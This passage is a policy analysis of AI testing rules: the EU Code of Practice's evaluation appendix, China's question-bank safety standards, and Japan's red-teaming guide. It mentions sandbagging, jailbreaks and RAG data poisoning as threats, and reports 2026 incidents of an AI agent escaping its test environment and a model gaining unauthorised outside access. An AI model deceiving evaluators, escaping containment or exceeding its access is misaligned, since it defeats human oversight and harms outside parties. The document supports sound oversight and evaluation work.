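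### What Appendix 3 requires of the tests

Appendix 3 of the Code governs the evaluations in a full risk assessment, which a company must complete before release. Lighter tests during development don't have to follow it.

Every evaluation needs to be rigorous, with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting. A company can support this with large samples, repeated runs or figures on how often the judges agreed. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

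This definition of reproducibility suits a benchmark much better than a human red team, because a company can give the AI Office the benchmark's questions and code.

**Elicitation.** Testers must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out what the model can do. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse because it detects a test. Their elicitation must at least match that of the attackers in the company's scenarios. Firm A's choice of the lone graduate therefore lowers the most concrete minimum in this part of the Code.

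The Code of Practice's rules against model theft describe an outside attacker roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million, so companies that prepare for this attacker are preparing for much the same threat. Appendix 3 has no such profile for people who misuse a model, although NIST had offered three illustrative ones in January 2025.

Signatories to the Code must test whether their safeguards work as planned, how far people can get round them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The tests must include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its guardrails) or retraining the model to remove those guardrails. The more a signatory relies on its safeguards to call a risk acceptable, the broader and deeper the tests should be.

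Under the Code, an evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Examples of suitable qualifications are a PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a well-regarded evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. Teams also need enough computing power, staff and time, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code's example of enough time is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

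Firm A's two-day exercise would fall far short of this for biological weapons. Firm B's six-week exercise would come much closer, but the firm would still have to test its guardrails and assess the other three listed risks. In this respect, the Code narrows the gap between the two firms much more than simply telling them to "red-team" does.

With two exceptions, outside evaluators must also test the model. They must be financially and operationally independent of the company and have adequate time, information and access.

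The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The newer model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must have no good reason to expect a materially greater risk. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code was published, even if it never went through the Code's risk assessment. The company must know that model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company can therefore use its own benchmark results as part of the case for not using outside testers.

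The second exception applies if the company starts looking early and still can't appoint anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Numbers, descriptions and open terms

| Part of Appendix 3 | Numbers | Descriptive requirements | Open terms |
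|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | None | Internal and external validity, reproducibility | "High" rigour |
| Elicitation | None | Match the attackers in the scenarios and the expected use | "State-of-the-art" |
| Tests of mitigations | None | Include adversarial pressure | "Appropriate" breadth and depth, "state-of-the-art" |
| Teams and resources | 20 business days, three years' experience | Technical and subject expertise, access to the least guarded version | "Adequate" access, computing power and staff |
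| Outside evaluators | 20 business days for a public call | Independence, two exceptions | "Adequately" qualified |

All three numbers in the table are examples, so a company could use different ones and still follow the Code. The minimum of five samples in the Model Report is binding, but it applies only to reporting and doesn't change how a company runs its tests.

The Code of Practice defines three of its open-ended terms. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk accept as the best available. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether a provider uses best practice, the state of the art or something newer.

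These definitions allow the requirements to become stricter as testing improves, without anyone amending the Code. But companies' habits determine what counts as best practice, and nobody publishes an official list of state-of-the-art methods for biology or cyberattacks, so two competent teams could each defend a different method. The Code partly addresses this by having signatories keep a justification for such choices, which the AI Office can request. The AI Office could use those justifications to reject a weak method, though probably only after the company had used it.

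### The dispute over indicators

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released in December 2024, had been more exact. It included key performance indicators (KPIs) meant to make it easier to check whether a company had kept a commitment.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, March 2025) no longer included key performance indicators, and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version. After receiving 336 submissions on the second draft, they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Readers of the final Code can therefore learn a good deal about how a company tested its model, but they have no common figure to compare it with.

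Two statements in the German lobby register present the industry's case in detail. Microsoft Deutschland GmbH sent them to the German economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025 (*EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, Lobbyregister, 2025).

In the February statement, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to having companies commit a specific percentage of engineering hours. It argued that this "risk[ed] locking in current approaches to risk assessment" and would discourage better techniques and automated tools, including for red-teaming. If a company promised 5 per cent of its engineers' time, and a new tool then did a week of their testing in an hour, the company would have to add unnecessary work or miss its target.

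That is a good argument against a quota of hours, which measures effort, but a weaker one against an indicator such as the share of attacks that succeed, because a company could change its attack methods every month and still report that share. Microsoft asked for outcome-oriented rules, but an indicator can also measure outcomes.

In its April statement, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft wanted outside assessment to be optional. It cited Recital 114, an explanatory passage in the Act that mentions "internal or independent external testing". It also argued that evaluation standards were "nascent", expert assessors were few, and nobody had shown that credentials such as a PhD made for better testers. It suggested encouraging outside assessment when a model posed additional risks, the company lacked expertise, and qualified assessors were available.

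The final text includes only some of what Microsoft wanted. Outside evaluation is still the default, although the two exceptions resemble parts of Microsoft's proposal. The qualifications are only indicative. Microsoft had also asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the list of risks that every company must assess, but they kept it.

Other industry groups thought the third draft was still too burdensome. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve associations called it an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and complained about reporting duties.

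People who wanted firmer measures thought the drafters had already conceded too much. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, warned that the Code could become one that "merely legitimizes existing practices". This objection is serious because the Code defines best practice by what providers accept. CAIDP, a US-based group that campaigns on AI and democracy, complained that the draft had moved away from the spirit of the Act on transparency and fundamental rights.

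Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that assessing several risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final Code requires signatories to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but manipulation is the only such risk on its list of risks they must assess.

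Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, disagreed with the industry about whether companies could cope with strict rules. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he judged that big companies could mostly meet even the most intensive requirements. That weakens the complaint about burden, at least for companies like Microsoft. It doesn't answer the objection about locking in methods, because a company can easily run a test that has stopped being useful.

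The two sides also disagreed about who had influence over the drafters. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, concluded that big technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process. This is plausible, since the chairs held separate workshops for providers, but it doesn't prove that lobbying caused the removal of the KPIs.

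Bitkom, a German digital industry association, welcomed the final Code's focus on results and its lack of prescribed methods, but also called the testing duties vague. It is hard to satisfy both preferences, because when a rule leaves the method to companies, they are less certain whether their methods are good enough.

### How signatories have applied the Code

No public study appears to compare signatories' practice with Appendix 3 item by item. Signatories send their full Model Reports to the AI Office, so outsiders must rely on what companies publish voluntarily and on comparisons designed for other purposes.

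The Future of Life Institute's 2026 comparison offers some encouraging evidence that developers' testing fits the Code. Anthropic uses subject experts and model variants without refusal training, which fits the Code's requirements for teams and access. Google's scenarios for each stage of an attack are close to the Code's required sequence of scenarios, tests and risk modelling.

Whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to what it publishes, however. The institute found no chemical or biological evaluations from Mistral, which had committed to signing, while Meta reported such tests despite refusing to sign. The published evidence doesn't show whether Mistral failed to test, sent the AI Office a report that the public can't see, or had a model that didn't qualify as having systemic risk.

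The time given to outside testers is easier to check against the Code, which offers at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. According to the institute's late-2025 figures, Google allowed up to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is enough to meet that figure. OpenAI, a leading signatory, gave outside testers at most three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5, or 15 business days, which falls short of it. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because it released GPT-5 in August 2025, only weeks after the Code came out, and the 20 days is an example rather than a minimum.

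Accounts of elicitation may have improved since the three spring 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues found incomplete, but outsiders can't easily tell. Signatories now have to describe their elicitation to the AI Office, but they may not publish the same description.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office couldn't enforce the duty during its first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The power to evaluate matters most for consistency, because the AI Office could run the same test on several companies' models instead of comparing their reports. However, its capacity to do so is limited, as its evaluation unit had a staff of 36 when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement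 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The AI Office began by asking companies for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received them. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

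Security incidents over the summer added urgency. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

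Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, reports that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies requests on subjects including security, external evaluation and monitoring. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The dispute matters for testing because an agent that escapes during an evaluation can cause harm before its developer has put the model on the market.

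In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission is still working out what some of the Code means. In October it published a study of the commitment on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the study gives companies priorities and a detailed checklist for the measure that most needed clarification. The study doesn't cover testing, but a similar checklist for Appendix 3 could help different teams interpret "adequate" access or "state-of-the-art"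 elicitation the same way.

By early December 2026, the AI Office appeared not to have fined a company over its model testing, restricted a model or published an evaluation of its own. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results itself, and to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

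## China's numerical test requirements for generative AI services

China sets minimum numbers and pass marks for its test, whereas nearly all the numbers in the EU's Code are examples. China's numbers appear in two texts. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a technical document usually called TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which came into force on 1 November 2025 and kept most of the numbers from TC260-003.

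TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its chairman is also a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, according to an agenda published by SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard and also take its test.

### Who takes the test and who marks it

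Both texts support China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI. SESEC describes TC260-003 as the standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of those rules. The 2025 standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, these include all typical public chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics.

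To get official clearance, a company normally files its generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). If its application only calls a model that someone else has already filed, the company registers it with the local CAC branch instead. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had been filed and 955 applications registered, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

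Under TC260-003, a company that files a service should submit an assessment report. It can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the assessment itself, at least three responsible people sign: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part. The 2025 standard does not include these provisions on assessors and signatures.

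"GB/T" marks a recommended standard. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that the requirements are not legally binding but may become binding in practice. A company that wants its filing accepted has a reason to follow them.

The authorities also run their own tests. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that CAC officials would test models' answers on political topics and President Xi Jinping. One company said its model had failed the first round for reasons it did not understand. Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who says lawyers have observed that many firms merely register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who says regulators began treating registration more like a licence. ChinaTalk also describes repeated rounds of official testing, which fits Sheehan's view better. Because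 of these tests, a company can meet every published numerical requirement and still fail on questions it has never seen.

### The test, step by step

Both texts list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

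The company writes a main question bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums total 1,130 questions, and the company can divide the other 870 required questions among the risks as it likes.

The company also writes a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the same 17 risks, and a bank of at least 500 questions that it should answer. The second bank covers China's political system, beliefs, history, "heroic martyrs" and nine other topics, with at least 20 questions on each. For a specialised model, the company can leave out topics that don't concern the model, but the first bank then has to cover them.

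Testers draw random samples of questions from the banks, put them to the model and compare the results with the pass marks. An answer to a question from the main bank is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks.

| Part of the test | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk types | 31 | 31 |
| Main question bank | 2,000 | 2,000, covering every language and type of content the service offers |
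| Questions per risk | 50 for 17 risks, 20 for the other 14 | Same |
| Sample from the main bank | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by keywords, 1,000 by a classification model | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by technical means such as keywords and classification models |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90 per cent in each check | Same |
| Sample from each refusal bank | 300 | 300 |
| Questions to refuse | At least 95 per cent refused | Same |
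| Questions to answer | At most 5 per cent refused | Same |

All the bank and sample sizes in the table are minimums. The best-known figures, 2,000 questions, 31 risks and a 90 per cent pass rate, are still in the 2025 standard, but they don't all have the same force. In 2024, TC260-003 used the word "should" for the figure of 2,000, and it states that recommendations of this kind don't affect the overall conclusion of an assessment. The 2025 standard gives that figure, the sample sizes and the two refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference". The 90 per cent pass rate is in the main text, as something a provider "shall" ensure.

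The main text also defines model-generated content as the model's own output before any other processing. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reports that companies in China build extra software to replace answers in real time. On a plain reading of the definition, a company can't count that software's corrections towards its 90 per cent. The 2023 US order left open whether to test the model or the whole system.

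### One service that passes and one that fails

Suppose two companies test new chatbots under the 2025 standard, one for homework and one for travel. All the results here are invented.

| Test | Needed to pass | Homework chatbot | Travel chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers checked by people | 900 acceptable | 908 | 941 |
| 1,000 answers checked by software | 900 acceptable | 921 | 950 |
| 300 questions to refuse | 285 refused | 288 | 294 |
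| 300 questions to answer | No more than 15 refused | 12 | 21 |

Under the standard's method, a chatbot must pass every test, and a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. A homework chatbot that passes all four tests therefore meets the standard, while a travel chatbot that does better on the first three but refuses 7 per cent of the questions it should answer fails. According to Asia Business Daily, the cap on refusals is meant to stop chatbots from avoiding political topics altogether. NIST's ARIA pilot also penalised needless refusals.

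Both verdicts are uncertain because they depend on which questions the testers drew. For a share *p* measured on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The homework chatbot's 90.8 per cent has a standard error of √(0.908 × 0.092/1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 89.0 to 92.6 per cent, so the chatbot's true rate could be below the pass mark. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it and the interval for the whole bank is narrower, but its lower end is still 89.5 per cent. The travel chatbot's interval for wrongly refused questions runs from about 4.1 to 9.9 per cent, so that chatbot may have failed only because of the questions drawn.

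If the question bank is large, a service with a true rate of 89 per cent has about a 17 per cent chance of reaching 900 in one sample of 1,000, and a service with a true rate of 91 per cent has about a 12 per cent chance of falling short. Neither text limits how often a company can draw a new sample, so a service at 89 per cent that draws four independent samples has a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once.

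The standard sets a pass mark but has no rule for uncertainty. The drafter could fix most of this with two small changes. One is to raise the pass mark for a sample of 1,000 from 900 to about 916, so that a service with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent would pass only about one time in 20. The other is to require the company to report every attempt.

### Same rule, different questions

The numbers are still useful because, unlike Firms A and B, two companies that followed the Chinese standard would report the same four measures, from samples of the same minimum size, on the same list of risks. An official could see at once if any of these were missing.

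The official still couldn't rank the two models, because each company writes its own questions. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 15 per cent of hard questions and 2 per cent of easy ones, and its company could use either of two banks of 2,000 questions that meet every minimum in the standard. If all the questions were hard, the model would score 85 per cent and fail. If the company wrote only the required 1,130 as hard questions and made the other 870 easy, the same model would score 90.7 per cent and pass.

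A service can also score well overall while failing every question on one subject, because no risk has its own pass mark. Nine of the 14 less heavily tested risks could account for as few as 180 of the 2,000 questions. A service that answered all 180 badly and the rest well would score 91 per cent on the full bank. Those nine risks could include privacy, defamation and trade secrets.

The 2025 standard says the question bank should fully cover every language the service supports, but it sets no minimum number of questions for each language. Guardrails can be weaker in some languages, as Llama's were at CAMLIS, so a bank with 1,950 questions in Chinese and 50 in English could easily miss a serious weakness.

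*JailBench* (2025) is based on these requirements but is a different test. Its team worked with security and language experts to turn them into 5 domains and 40 categories of risk. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), which uses its own Chinese risk list, has 1,567 multiple-choice questions and 563 risky questions. Chinese companies have as much freedom as these researchers in how they phrase their questions. They also write their own procedures for deciding whether an answer contains a risk, so two companies could mark the same answer differently.

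Under the standard, a company should update its question banks at least once a month. The updates help the banks keep up with new slang and news, but the same service's scores from March and June may then be based on different questions.

### What the test covers

Of the 1,130 questions that the minimums require, 400 concern the "socialist core values" group and 450 concern discrimination, so the test measures political conformity as well as harm. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, all strictly followed the official line on subjects such as the political system when asked the same questions in simplified Chinese. A high pass rate doesn't indicate that a model is safe in the sense used by NIST or the EU, since a model earns part of its score by giving answers that many people outside China would call censorship.

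Still, the list is more detailed than its Western counterparts. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a comparison of government rules and company policies, found that China's regulations describe risk in more detail than those of the EU or the US.

Most of the gaps in these requirements involve dangers that the EU's Code addresses. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive humans, copy itself, write malware or help create biological weapons, but it set no minimum number of questions for any of these. The 2025 standard omits this passage. A company could presumably include a question about pathogens under terrorism or national security, but it could also meet the minimum for both categories without one.

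### How companies prepare

Companies seem to prepare far more test questions than the published minimums. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal article that cites people familiar with the matter. According to the article, the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, and companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political subjects. Both ranges are at least ten times the published minimums, so if the figures are right, companies that treated TC260-003 as the whole requirement would have been badly underprepared.

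Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a later Wall Street Journal report, describes a "cottage industry" of agencies that train chatbots for the test as tutors prepare students for an exam. The article also mentions a "2,000-question exam", which is misleading because the standard contains no questions. It requires only samples from a question bank that the company writes. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, explains that Beijing cares about the outcome because it sees AI as crucial to the economy and the military but also fears that it could destabilise society.

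If several clients of one agency used the same question bank, their scores would be easier to compare but might be less informative, because a model can learn the expected answers. For safer training, the standard suggests that a company use a bank of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs" to improve the model and then test it again. The standard does not require the company to keep those questions out of the bank it uses for the official pass rate, which makes it easy for the model to learn the answers.

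### Fixed questions and attackers who adapt

The test required by the Chinese rules is closer to a benchmark that each company writes for itself than to red-teaming. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* nevertheless describes the rules as requiring red-teaming, with minimum requirements for the test data and acceptable levels of risk. Unlike a red-teamer, a tester who follows the standard's method can record a refusal and go on to the next question. A company may, but need not, include known jailbreaks in its question bank. The standard mentions adversarial attacks only as something to look for when monitoring what users type.

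*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models used in education, suggests that models with high refusal rates can still be vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Chinese models refused 94.7 to 99.7 per cent of the questions in its refusal tests, while US models refused 39.5 to 50.4 per cent. But several of the Chinese models scored only 40 to 70 per cent on resistance to adversarial prompts, where GPT-5.4 scored 100 per cent and Claude 90.2 per cent. All the models answered nearly all the harmless questions.

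One would expect this if developers had trained their models for China's two refusal tests, though *ELBench* can't show that the standard is the cause. Some of its refusal questions concern region-specific subjects, which probably lowers the US scores. The results do show that a model can refuse about 95 per cent of risky questions and still comply when someone tries harder. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a Chinese-language safety benchmark, also concludes from earlier work that a refusal rate alone doesn't adequately measure safety.

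### Newer standards

China is drafting more AI standards, but it isn't clear that any of them will require an adaptive attacker. At TC260's meetings in spring 2026, the working group on AI security discussed proposals on AI agents, human-like chat services and code generation, according to SESEC's agenda. None of the titles mentions red-teaming or adversarial testing, although the titles don't show which methods the proposals contain. In May, the national computer emergency response team announced an AI cybersecurity testing initiative guided by the CAC and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*.

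The most important of the new texts may be a standard on the security of AI agents, which will be mandatory, unlike GB/T 45654. The Standardization Administration of China included it in a June 2026 plan, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), which gives the drafters 18 months and does not specify a test method. They will have to decide how to set a pass mark for software that can send emails or delete files, where one bad action may matter more than many bad answers.

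## Step-by-step guides from Japan's institute, ISO and OWASP

China's standard sets sample sizes and pass marks for a chatbot but contains little about how to attack one. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) takes a company through 15 steps, from the first proposal to the follow-up on repairs, but leaves the company to decide how often to try an attack, what counts as success and how much risk to accept.

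ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are preparing a specification on red-teaming. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, released a manual in October 2026. These texts are voluntary and focus on procedure, the third of the five levels of specification.

### Scope and roles in the Japanese guide

The guide covers systems that contain a large language model, the kind of model behind most chatbots. The institute wants companies to test the whole system, because they can rent a well-tested model and still connect it to a badly protected database.

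The Japanese institute's guide defines red-teaming as checking, from an attacker's point of view, whether an organisation's safety measures and its arrangements for responding to attacks work. Under this definition, unlike the one in the 2023 US order, a company would struggle to present a list of ordinary exam questions as red-teaming.

Four groups share the work:

- The *attack planner/conductor* designs and carries out the attacks, and must be independent of the manager responsible for the system.
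- *AI system experts* include data scientists and people who know the field, such as doctors and pharmacists for a medical chatbot.
- The *development and provision manager* is in charge of building or supplying the system, finds the budget and later has to fix the faults.
- Other departments, such as risk management and information security, join as needed.

The attack planner's independence has limits. The planner writes a report of the results, but the system's manager then writes the final report, which estimates the effect on the business and goes to senior executives if necessary. A manager with a launch date to meet has a reason to call a fault minor. Asking for both reports would help executives guard against this.

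### The 15 steps applied to a company chatbot

The Japan AI Safety Institute published the first version of its guide in September 2024, then tried out the method and published a revision in March 2025. According to the institute, the trial used a chatbot that answered employees' questions from internal business documents. The chatbot relied on *retrieval-augmented generation*, which searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model to write an answer.

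**Planning (steps 1 to 5).** The system's manager or the security department proposes the exercise, and executives approve it. The company then finds a budget and a team, hiring outside specialists if its own staff lack the skills.

In step 3, the team studies diagrams of the system and sorts its parts by origin. If the company rents the language model, testers can usually attack it only from outside, without seeing how it works, which is called *black-box testing*. If the company wrote the search software, testers can also study its design and code, which is called *white-box testing*. The team must also choose whether to test the live system, a realistic copy or the developers' version. An attack on the live system could disrupt employees' work, but results from a copy may not apply to the live system.

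The team then prepares accounts and agrees when to stop and whom to call if something breaks. It can also ask security staff to switch off or ignore alerts, because the attacks could set off a great many. But the report of results should state whether the system's operator noticed the successful attacks, and a team that had the alerts switched off would learn little about that.

**Attacking (steps 6 to 10).** The team develops *risk scenarios*, which describe what could go wrong and what damage would follow. It turns these into *attack scenarios*, which describe where an attacker would start and which techniques they would combine. If the team skips a high-risk scenario for ethical or social reasons, it should still document the scenario in the report. Readers can then see that the team knew of the risk but did not test it.

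The attacks have three stages. The team first tries a large number of known attacks on the model, mostly with automated tools. For example, a tool might tell the model to play a role, or it might put a forbidden word into code. These tools report many false successes, so a specialist has to check them by hand. The team then takes the techniques that worked and adapts them to this chatbot. Finally, it attacks the whole system, changing the prompts in response to the system's answers.

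The team keeps logs throughout the exercise and takes screenshots of successful attacks. Afterwards, it asks the company to delete the temporary accounts and restore any defences the company had relaxed.

**Reporting (steps 11 to 15).** For each successful attack, the report should contain the actual prompts and replies, and the team's reason for counting the attack as a success. A second team could use these to repeat the attack, but the report is confidential, so that team will usually belong to the same company. NIST's January 2025 draft asked only for a high-level summary of red-team results. The Japanese institute's list of contents for the report does not include the number of attempts or the share that succeeded, though the team should be able to calculate both from its logs.

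The manager then draws up an improvement plan, and executives follow its progress. The company may attack the system again to check the fixes. It should repeat the red-teaming periodically, or after changes such as new hidden instructions for the model.

### How the team chooses its scenarios

The institute calls it "imperative" that the risk scenarios address seven subjects: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, and robustness (stable behaviour when the input is unexpected). It excludes explainability, data quality and verifiability, which are also on its general list for evaluating AI safety.

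The company also decides how high a standard its system needs to meet on each subject. The sample worksheet in the Japan AI Safety Institute's annex sets a high standard for toxic output, misinformation and security, and a medium one for privacy and robustness. It sets a low one for fairness and unintended use, and greys both out because they have lower priority. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that finds office documents. But a company could also set a low standard for fairness in a system that screens job applicants, and its worksheet would still list fairness even though the company had hardly tested it.

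The worksheet has seven scenarios for the document chatbot:

1. A malicious prompt makes it reveal secrets or misbehave.
2. Someone puts false data into the document database and so changes its answers.
3. An attacker overloads the system until it slows down or stops.
4. Improper input leads to harmful replies, such as discriminatory remarks.
5. Employees see documents they have no permission to open, because the chatbot's access rights don't match their own.
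6. An administrator uploads a document by mistake that users should not see.
7. Garbled input makes the answers unstable.

To decide which of these to test, the team rates each from 1 to 3 for impact and for the feasibility of the attack, then adds the two numbers. The institute stresses that this method is only an example.

| | Feasibility high (3) | Feasibility medium (2) | Feasibility low (1) |
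|---|---|---|---|
| Impact high (3) | 6, high risk | 5, high risk | 4, medium risk |
| Impact medium (2) | 5, high risk | 4, medium risk | 3, medium risk |
| Impact low (1) | 4, medium risk | 3, medium risk | 2, low risk |

This grid improves on the template for US infrastructure assessments, which covered neither likelihood nor the level of risk. But feasibility here mostly measures how much skill an attack takes, not how likely anyone is to try it. Adding the ratings also treats very different risks as equal. An attack that any employee could carry out but that causes a brief slowdown scores 4, and so does one that takes rare expertise but shuts down the whole system.

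The fifth scenario shows how much the selection of scenarios depends on judgement. The worksheet first rates the scenario's feasibility as medium to high, then lowers it to low because nobody managed access rights in the test environment. The overall rating falls to "medium to low", and the scenario is dropped from the exercise. But the grid rates high impact and low feasibility as a medium risk, and a note on the worksheet sets medium as the threshold for inclusion, so another team using the same worksheet could have kept the scenario.

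Dropping it is defensible if every user of the test system could read every document. But a company where only the personnel department may open salary files would make a serious omission if it copied the sample unchanged.

### Same steps, different findings

Suppose the company keeps the scenario about access rights. The main guide has a similar example on privacy, with three checks. First, the team checks whether the database holds more confidential employee information than it needs. Then a tester poses as a colleague and tries to get some of that information from the model. If the model reveals it, the team checks whether the output filters block the reply.

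Two teams could follow these instructions and still reach different conclusions about the chatbot. One might log in as a curious sales assistant, and the other as an IT contractor who knows how the database is organised. If the chatbot reveals that a colleague earns "between 60,000 and 70,000 euros", one team might count this as a leak, while the other might count only an exact figure.

The number of attempts matters just as much. The institute warns that an attack that fails once may succeed later, because a model's answers vary. It therefore advises the team to set clear criteria for success and a matching number of attempts, but it doesn't suggest a number. Suppose each try of an attack has an independent 5 per cent chance of working. A team that tries it *n* times has a chance of 1 − 0.95^*n* of seeing it work at least once. With three tries the chance is about 14 per cent, and with fifty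 about 92 per cent. A team that made three tries would probably report that the chatbot had resisted the attack, even though a team that made fifty would very likely report a leak.

The institute also acknowledges that manual red-teaming may depend on the knowledge and skill of the person doing it, and that there is "no fixed procedure" for adapting known attacks to a particular system. So the guide is more precise about the work around the attacks, such as approvals, records and repairs, than about the attacks themselves, where two teams are most likely to differ.

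### The argument for using existing software tests

The Japanese institute built its method on conventional security red-teaming and added material on language models. Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US cyber agency CISA, went further in a 2024 blog post, *AI Red Teaming*. They argued, for three reasons, that AI red-teaming must fit inside the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that engineers already use for software.

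First, software has always been able to hurt people. In 1986, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The flaws included a *race condition*, an error that occurs when operations run in the wrong order and is often hard to reproduce.

Second, engineers already test whether software is reliable in unfamiliar situations. For example, automated brakes have to cope with slippery roads and unexpected pedestrians.

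The third is that ordinary software is unpredictable too, so AI is not the only software that needs repeated trials. Spring and Bawa cite a 2021 flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, where changing one or a few bytes of input could give an attacker total control of the machine. They also cite Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of what anyone can prove about programs in general. The theorem doesn't support their point well, because it applies even to programs that give the same output every time. Race conditions are a much better example of software behaving differently from one run to the next.

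Spring and Bawa argue persuasively that a company that already records faults, assigns someone to fix them and tests the repair doesn't need a second system for its chatbot. They concede that AI requires new tools and benchmarks but treat this as a matter of tactics. The tactics, though, are the hard part of making tests consistent. An engineer can measure whether a car stopped in time, but two testers can read the same friendly remark from a chatbot and disagree about whether it is a failure.

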